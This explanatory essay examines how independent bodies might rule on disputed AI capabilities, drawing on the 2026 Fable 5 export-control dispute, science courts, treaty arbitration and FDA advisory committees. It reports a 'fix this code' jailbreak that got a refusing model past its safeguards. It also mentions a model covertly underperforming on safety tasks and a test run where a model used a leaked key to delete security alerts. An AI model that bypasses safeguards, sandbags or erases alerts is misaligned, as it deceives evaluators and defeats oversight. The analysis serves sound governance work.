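# Designing independent bodies to rule on disputed AI capabilities

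## What is in dispute when an AI capability is contested

An AI capability is something that an artificial intelligence model can do, such as writing working software, planning a laboratory experiment or finding a security flaw in a computer program. Researchers have always argued about capabilities, but for a long time these disputes had few practical consequences. They now have more. Developers, the companies that train the models, promise in their safety policies to add protections once a model reaches some level of ability, and governments have begun to restrict particular models because of what officials believe they can do. When the developer, the government and outside testers disagree, somebody's view has to prevail. In a June 2026 dispute over two models made by the company Anthropic, the view of the officials with the legal power to act prevailed. The obvious alternative is an independent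 body that hears both sides and rules, and the first step in designing one is to work out what it would rule on.

The body would issue capability determinations, which are findings that a given model, in a given set-up, can or cannot do a specified thing to a specified level. An example is "This model, with a place to run code and fifty attempts at each program, finds and exploits an unknown flaw in at least three of these ten programs." "This model can hack" would not qualify, because nobody could say what would refute it. Determinations matter in practice mostly because they establish whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a law, contract or company policy requires some action.

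A dispute over an AI capability can be about what the model is able to do or about what the public can get it to do. The two can differ because a safeguard stops users from drawing on a dangerous ability but leaves the ability in place. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training.

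People also confuse several jobs that an institution might do. An evaluator tests a model and reports the result. An auditor checks whether a company did what a rule or its own policy required, such as running the tests it had promised, so a company whose promised tests were weak may still get a clean report. A regulator writes or enforces rules and imposes the consequences. An adjudicator hears the sides of a dispute and rules on it. One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. Within the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports. Neither office adjudicates disputes between the department and a developer.

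### Why competent testers disagree

Testers can get very different results even when the capability poses no danger and everyone acts in good faith. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games in March (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), people could solve all of them and the best AI models scored under 1%. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. The same model scored 70.3% in the foundation's standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

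The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and sends back its moves. OpenAI's staff had looked into this in July, puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it, and the score on the public games roughly tripled.

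ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. Neither side had made a mistake, because ARC Prize wanted to know how models from different companies compare under the same plain conditions, while OpenAI wanted to know how its model performs under the conditions its customers get. By September, ARC Prize was running both harnesses, and it promised in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* to publish both scores, with labels, from then on.

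| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, OpenAI's own runs) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (best scores) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Other testing choices also affect the score. ARC Prize varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra did, and in the standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum (oddly, it was 35.2% at "none"). In the adapted harness it never fell below 96.7%. The runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so a tester on a small budget might get only one of these scores. In another setup, the model could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together.

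Suppose a contract required some action once a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra would be well above or well below that score depending on how the contract's wording was interpreted, so further testing would not settle which.

Safeguards add a complication that puzzle games don't have. Anthropic ships its Fable models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken without the classifiers applies to a model the public can't use. A score taken with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic retunes them. A model might also perform below its ability without showing any sign of it, a possibility Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. A careful tester would then report too low a score in good faith.

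### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the public version, carried what the company described as its strongest safeguards yet. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers joined the company's staff in attacking those safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the release. A person close to the company said that the government had approved the release, teiss reported. The company's source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made the weaker claim that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government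 did not object.

The safeguards could be broken, and Anthropic had not claimed otherwise. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that on release day the British institute's head of adversarial testing announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of blocked abilities. But the finding that set off the crisis came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell access to its models. Amazon's researchers gave Fable software with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but when asked to "fix this code", it wrote patches, and the researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts for testing them. This description, reported in Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026), comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had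 shown Amazon's report. The worry is that an attacker could use the same request to find flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

Amazon told Anthropic first. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials during a call about something else, according to an 18 June report in Fortune (2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

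On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. an "is-informed" letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence for something that had not required one. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities apart in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about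 10 p.m.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei declined. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the government then acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". A senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, accusing the company of brushing off the concerns. Officials told the channel that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* gave a different explanation, a suspicion that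 a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June contradicts most of this. The company wrote that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It also wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already public flaws, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. A source close to the company denied to Fox Business that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. Both accounts of that Friday are consistent with officials wanting Fable down and Anthropic leaving it up. They differ on whether Anthropic also refused a repair, and on how much officials had told it about what needed repairing.

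Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the department had evaluated the diversion risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to go to a list of trusted partners, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier which, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Lutnick's letter, as DW relates, tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. On X he wrote that he had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to a 1 July report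 by Fortune (2026), but that phrase does not correspond to any test.

### The evidence and who checked it

Outsiders could inspect very little of the evidence while it mattered. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* examined the case, the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials. Outsiders therefore knew the research mainly through Anthropic and Moussouris, who thought the response was far out of proportion to the report. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories had real expertise, but their signatures were not test results.

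Anthropic tried the tasks in Amazon's report on weaker models and announced on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight comparison models that Anthropic named, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. These results are the best technical evidence in the dispute, though they come from the party with the most to lose. CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards, but the public heard about its results only from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

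The order received hardly any review before it was issued. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not have to. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether the bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to CAISI. No CAISI assessment from before 12 June that supported the order has come to light, and Anthropic's later description of CAISI's opinion suggests that CAISI did not support it.

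### Four questions in one dispute

The dispute over "the jailbreak" involved at least four separate questions: whether the model can perform the disputed task, whether that adds anything to what other tools offer, whether the result meets a threshold, and what should follow. The jailbreak's existence could not have settled all of them, though people on both sides talked as if it would.

Nobody denied that Fable, asked to fix flawed code, found and patched the flaws, but officials and Anthropic disagreed about what that proved. Officials saw a way to reach the full capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic saw a lapse at the cautious outer edge of its safeguards, where the classifiers deliberately block plenty of harmless work. Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "jailbreak". In an earlier dispute, Anthropic had told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards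 and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's result hardly meets that definition, but it does meet the simpler one, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, because the model first refused and then complied. Moussouris wrote that such requests are no "guardrail bypass", yet she also said of the researchers that "they were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails", in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

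The sharpest dispute was over what Fable added to tools that anyone could already use, and the two sides were comparing different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were no threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That compares whole models, and Anthropic agrees, describing Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's retests compared the outputs in Amazon's report. Both claims can be true. The deciding question is whether the "fix this code" request gave users of Fable the abilities that only Mythos has, which the retests do not fully answer. They show that Amazon's demonstration was no evidence of special ability, but tasks that every model passes are too easy to show what the same request might have produced on harder targets. A tester could have found out by trying the request on tasks that separate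 Mythos from the rest, such as the British institute's two simulated networks for hacking tests, which Mythos was the first model to complete.

The government had not published a threshold, so no one could say whether any of this met it. The official's "bar" was the model itself. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that once Commerce knew which technical parameters worried it, it could publish a control that showed all developers what the limit was. Anthropic complained that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release anything. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also thinks jailbreak-proof models are unattainable for now, and lists the acceptable degree of imperfection among the questions that the partial release left unresolved. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft,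 Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. "Fix this code" would presumably score low on the first measure and, after a week of headlines, very high on the last. The 30 June proposal gave no rule for combining the scores, and without one the scale can't rank jailbreaks by overall severity.

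People also disagree about what should be done, and their positions don't always follow from their views of the facts. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak but still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down. Moussouris held that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the first part, if Anthropic's 99% figure holds, but right that a fix would have a downside. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to an order that was issued without a statutory process or stated facts and that affected every user.

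No neutral body had the authority to rule, and each candidate had some tie to a party or the wrong remit. CAISI had the skill and the access, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. The British institute answers to another government and had itself been attacking the safeguards. Moussouris, the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report, was reviewing it at Anthropic's request, and an unnamed official described her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", according to Kahn. She therefore had no standing with the side that needed persuading. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada did take a case to court, but reportedly argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, which a judge can decide without finding out what Fable can do.

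A neutral body with Amazon's report and access to both models could probably have answered the questions about ability and added value within days, since the work amounts to repeating Anthropic's comparison on harder tasks. It could not have said whether Fable crossed a threshold, because nobody had set one. It also might not have prevented the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. That complaint is about the company's conduct, which a finding about the model's abilities would not have addressed.

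## Writing the question the body will answer

A panel could not usefully answer the question "Is this model too dangerous in cyber?" Like the claim "This model can hack", it doesn't specify a task, level of skill or target. It also calls for a value judgement about what risks people will accept in return for the model's benefits, and technical experts have no special authority to make that judgement.

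Official wording is often little better, and in the Fable 5 dispute officials had published no threshold at all. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 and found general agreement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. But they also note that some people use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability, while others use it to mean a level of ability paired with adequate safeguards. A panel that didn't know which was meant might test the wrong thing.

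### The science court

In 1967, the American scientist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a way to separate technical questions from political ones in the journal *Science*. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he was concerned with "mixed decisions", in which politicians have to act before scientists agree and the science is hard to separate from moral choices. He distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted an institution that would isolate the scientific part of a decision, keep judges separate from advocates and publish its findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. Journalists called the proposed institution the "science court", though he never liked the name.

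A task force under President Gerald Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz, worked out the procedure in 1976. Each side would first list its factual claims, and any that the other side accepted would go straight into the final report. Advocates for each side would then argue over the rest in public. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the arguments but were less likely to have taken a side. They would rule on each contested claim or report that nobody knew enough to rule. Kantrowitz (1977) wrote in *Science Court Experiment* that the court would make no decisions or recommendations about public action, and that its findings would help non-scientists to decide.

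The plan for a science court came close to a full test. About 250 people discussed it at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. Then Jimmy Carter became president. He had supported the principle, but his administration let the project lapse. Kantrowitz later said that officials and their scientific allies did not want an institution they might not be able to control. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993), a sociologist who served on the task force, attributed the outcome to the new administration's other priorities. He thought the name "science court" also hurt the project, because it reminded people of the authorities who judged Galileo.

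The best-known attempt to use the procedure was in Minnesota, where Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line. According to *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980), the court would have had no legal power and considered only health and safety, and construction would have continued in the meantime. The farmers also objected to the route, the secrecy of the planning and the claim that anyone needed the line. They agreed to take part if construction stopped, but the utilities refused, and the court never sat. Tripp was one of the protesters and is hardly neutral, but Jurs also reports that a mediator failed to get the parties to agree. Even a perfectly worded question about electric fields would have left most of the farmers' complaints unanswered, and the answer would have come after the towers went up.

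### Whether facts can be separated from values

Many critics thought the court's basic rule was impossible to follow. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions matter is already a political act. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk favours a redesigned science court, but she says in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that people can't debate the science separately from how it will be used.

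Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, made the objection more precise by looking at chemicals that might cause cancer. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. With the same data, a different cut-off can turn a negative study into a positive one. The 5% cut-off limits false alarms, which suits a scientist adding to a body of knowledge, but a public health agency may worry more about missing a real danger. So judges can't answer "Does this chemical cause cancer?" without deciding which mistake is worse. Judges who refused to make such choices could report little more than the number of tumours in each group of animals, which wouldn't help a policymaker much.

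In reply, Mazur described asking two scientists who believed that power lines were hazardous to list their factual claims. He sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims "vague and untestable". The two scientists rewrote the claims, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. Mazur accepted that values enter all human discussion. He wanted to remove only those that divide the two sides, and he thought this was easy in practice. People can ask whether the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, made residents ill without first agreeing on what the residents are owed.

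Mazur's evidence comes from a few university exercises, and he stopped the one on power lines before any judge had ruled. The exercises show that opponents can agree on how to word a factual question, but Cranor's problem arises when someone has to answer it. The two positions are compatible if the people with authority over the policy first make the value choices, such as how large an effect matters and which error they fear more, and write them into the question. The panel can then measure without making those choices itself.

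Mazur also found that existing knowledge could not resolve any of the claims still in dispute at the end of his trials, usually for lack of data. He concluded that the court didn't need judges, only a referee to help the two sides list what they agreed and disagreed on. His argument is weaker for disputes about AI capabilities, because a panel with access to a model can often run the missing test within days, whereas studies of illness near power lines take years.

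Mazur (1981) pointed out that a science court couldn't even reject the idea that apple juice is harmful, because it is so hard to prove that something doesn't exist. A panel likewise can't prove that a model will never manage some task, however much effort people put into elicitation. It can find that the model failed within a stated budget, so the question has to specify that budget. Mazur also warned that advocates might hide behind words such as "probably", which give judges no criterion.

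### The Indus Waters Treaty's sorting rule

Even a well-written question has to go to the right people. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the use of the rivers India and Pakistan share, has a rule for this. A disagreement begins as a "question" for two commissioners, one from each country. If they can't settle it and it concerns a technical matter listed in an annexure, it becomes a "difference" and goes to a neutral expert. Any other unresolved question becomes a "dispute" and goes to a court of arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administers both sets of proceedings described below, calls the neutral expert a highly qualified engineer and the court a panel of lawyers and engineers.

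The two countries have argued for a decade over which track applies to two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. Pakistan requested a court of arbitration on 19 August 2016, and on 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert. The bank has said that the treaty gives it no power to decide which process takes priority, according to the law firm site International Arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* records that the bank appointed Michel Lino as the expert in October 2022. The court of arbitration ruled in July 2023 that it was competent to hear Pakistan's case. India did not appear, and maintains that the treaty forbids parallel proceedings on the same issues, according to The Wire's *India rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty award*. In January 2025 Lino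 decided that he was also competent, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026).

In May 2026 the court issued an award on maximum pondage, roughly the amount of water that a plant may hold back for its own operation. The limit depends on hydrology, which an engineer can assess, and on the meaning of the treaty, so each side could defend its choice of track. In August the court restricted construction at Ratle until Lino's final decision, which is expected in July 2027, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*. That would be almost eleven years after India asked for an expert. The disagreement over tracks is one cause of the trouble. Another is that India suspended the treaty in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir and rejects the court's ruling that it had no right to.

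International Arbitration concludes that a treaty with two tracks should specify which goes first and how far a ruling on one binds the other. The designer of an AI body could also name one official to sort the questions by a short deadline, and that official's decision would be final. The official would send questions about what a model can do to the technical panel, and questions about what a law or contract means to a judge or arbitrator, who would normally rule first. If waiting for that ruling would take too long, the panel could test the model under each plausible reading and report all the results.

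### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, had tied parts of their partnership to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI alone could once decide when this had happened, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). Under new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Confirmation by the panel would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if those hadn't already expired in 2030.

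The companies didn't publish the definition of AGI that the panel would apply, though in February 2026 they announced that the definition in their contract was unchanged. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the earlier versions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this, a panel would have to decide whether to count work by jobs, hours or wages, and how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, the test was reportedly whether OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Accountants can check past profits, but a panel applying this test would have to forecast future ones, which depend on customers and competitors as well as on the technology.

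The announcement also left out who would choose the experts, what they could test, how sure they had to be and how long they could take. It didn't say whether Microsoft could ask for a ruling if OpenAI never declared AGI. The private contract may have covered some of this.

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer that the AGI condition is gone. If so, the companies dropped it before any panel is known to have ruled, and replaced a capability threshold with a date and a sum of money, which anyone can check. This works for two parties who only need to divide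 revenue, but a regulator worried about dangerous abilities can't do the same, because nobody knows when a model will acquire them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and two words in a policy

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the protections it will add as models become more capable. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

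*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the claim. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said this model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI had given this clarification in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The phrase matters legally because, since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines that could run into millions of dollars.

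Most of this quarrel was about wording. If high cyber ability alone triggers the safeguards, the model's autonomy is irrelevant and there is nothing to test. Only OpenAI's reading, under which autonomy also matters, raises a factual question, and that question is badly specified. The company admits that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report in question, gives the critics some support. It says the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", although a model can improve and still fall short of a threshold.

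OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It labeled the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. For autonomy, it left the safeguards off because the model hadn't demonstrated the ability. Either approach might be defensible, but the company wouldn't have had the choice if its framework had stated what to do after an inconclusive test. In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models in large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

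### A question that a panel could answer

OpenAI's framework defines High cyber ability partly as "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Testing for this requires deciding how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated networks don't yet represent such targets, so it regards passing its three cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. As a result, the company could not rule High in or out, and a panel using the same definition would probably be unable to either.

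Suppose that a regulator fears that unskilled criminals will use a model to break into medium-sized companies. Instead of asking whether the model is too dangerous, it could ask this (the numbers are only illustrations):

> Testers use a version of Model M that does not refuse requests. They give it a Linux computer with common attack tools and the developer's memory settings, but no human help. The model then attacks ten simulated company networks that the developer has never seen. Each attempt may use up to 1,000 turns and $500 of computing. (a) Does the model gain administrator control, by any route and before the network's alarms lock it out, in at least 20% of attempts? (b) Is its success rate at least 10 percentage points higher than that of the best freely downloadable model under the same conditions? The body answers each part yes or no only if it has 95% confidence in that answer,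 and otherwise answers "not determined".

The words "by any route" are there because OpenAI had to decide during its tests whether to count success by an unintended route. In one simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model could no longer succeed, and the published table lists the scenario as a failure. Listing it that way is reasonable if the aim is to measure a particular skill, but a criminal would have used the key.

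Refusals cause a similar problem. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which lowered its score. OpenAI counts such responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This avoids underestimating the model but may overestimate it. Testing a version that doesn't refuse is better, though the developer has to supply one. A regulator concerned with what the public can get the model to do would need a separate question about the model with its safeguards on.

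The question is worded in terms of a success rate because a pass can hide a very low one. OpenAI counted a simulated network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass this test 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). A model that failed all 16 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. One success may be all that matters if attackers can keep trying unnoticed, but the rate matters more if each failure alerts the target.

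Results from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, show why the question needs a comparison. The model solved 72% of Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which might alarm an official who saw only that figure. But GPT-5.2-Codex had solved 75% and GPT-5.2-thinking 80%. The 80% figure came from a different harness, so it doesn't prove that the older model was better. This is why the question above requires the same conditions for both models it compares. The question uses a freely downloadable model for comparison because nobody can withdraw one after its release.

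The confidence level, which the panel's standard of proof should set, determines how much testing the panel needs. With 20 attempts on each network, or 200 in all, about 50 successes would justify a yes to part (a) and 30 or fewer would justify a no. Anything in between would be "not determined", and the panel could run more attempts. Part (b) is harder to answer because, at success rates like these, the model would have to beat its rival by about 16 points in the test to establish a true lead of at least 10. Both answers would apply only to these ten networks. To generalize to other company networks, the panel would need to test more networks, since extra attempts on the same ten wouldn't help much.

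The regulator should choose the 20% and the 10 points, because those numbers reflect how much risk it will accept. Before testing starts, the panel could send the draft to both sides, as Mazur did with the power-line scientists, and ask them to mark anything they consider untestable or unfair. The developer might say that few criminals would spend $500 on an attempt, and the regulator might say that some would spend far more. They can settle this fairly easily while neither knows the result, but afterwards each would have a reason to prefer whichever budget gave the answer it wanted.

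## Advisory committees of the kind drug regulators use

Once a regulator has settled on an answerable question, the people who answer it need not be the people who act on the answer. In the simplest form the body could take, a committee of outside experts hears the evidence and votes, and an official who is free to disregard the vote makes the decision. The best-known committees of this kind advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. They took their current form under a 1972 law, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Their cases resemble disputes over AI models in that a company wants to sell a product, agency staff doubt the company's evidence, and few outsiders can judge who is right.

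### One drug's path through a committee

RP1 is an engineered virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. The FDA rejected it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. After its maker, Replimune, applied a third time, the agency referred the application to an advisory committee.

The division reviewing a product usually decides whether the FDA will hold such a meeting, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. The agency mostly consults committees about important new kinds of drug and difficult decisions. The FDA's leadership seems to have prompted the RP1 meeting. Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, had said publicly that he wanted more meetings, and a former FDA official quoted in BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* credited the new leadership with this one.

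The FDA also picks the members, some of whom serve for years and others for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings. The median committee had 15 members, and half of all participants were temporary. The committee that considered RP1 had only four standing members, and the FDA could wait until two days before the meeting to name the rest, which gave Replimune little time to find out who would judge its evidence.

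Agency staff also write the questions. The committee had to say whether the results of Replimune's main study were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", as Gardner (2026) reports in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*. This wording combines a technical question with a value judgement. The study had no comparison group, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether its results were evaluable. Whether a benefit is "meaningful" depends on how much improvement patients and doctors think is worth having. A member who thought the results were evaluable but doubted they were meaningful would have had to vote no, and the tally wouldn't have shown why.

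Before the meeting, the agency and the company each submit a briefing paper. In its paper, the FDA suggested that Replimune's statistical method had inflated the number of patients who responded to treatment. *Replimune's rollercoaster* (Carey) reports that Replimune's shares fell by about 38% before the committee had heard either side.

The law requires committee meetings to be open to the public, with rare exceptions. Company and agency scientists present their cases, committee members question them, and at many meetings patients and other outsiders can speak. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used meeting transcripts and a statistical model of how members learn from one another, and found that deliberation made the committees' decisions significantly more accurate.

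On 30 July the committee voted 10–3 in Replimune's favour, against the view of the FDA's scientists. The vote wasn't binding, but the agency approved the drug a week later. The approval is conditional on a larger trial that should produce results in late 2027, according to Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared committee votes with the FDA's final actions for 376 meetings held between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from its advisers' recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter, for example by refusing a product they had supported. It departed more often when the committee was divided and when the meeting was about a product's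 safety. Public speakers, media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference to how often it departed.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviews the minutes of 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 meetings where the two could be compared. But when the FDA disagreed with its advisers about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than they were.

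The length of the follow-up explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues followed up for no more than a year after the vote, while Daval and colleagues counted at one year and again in November 2022.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

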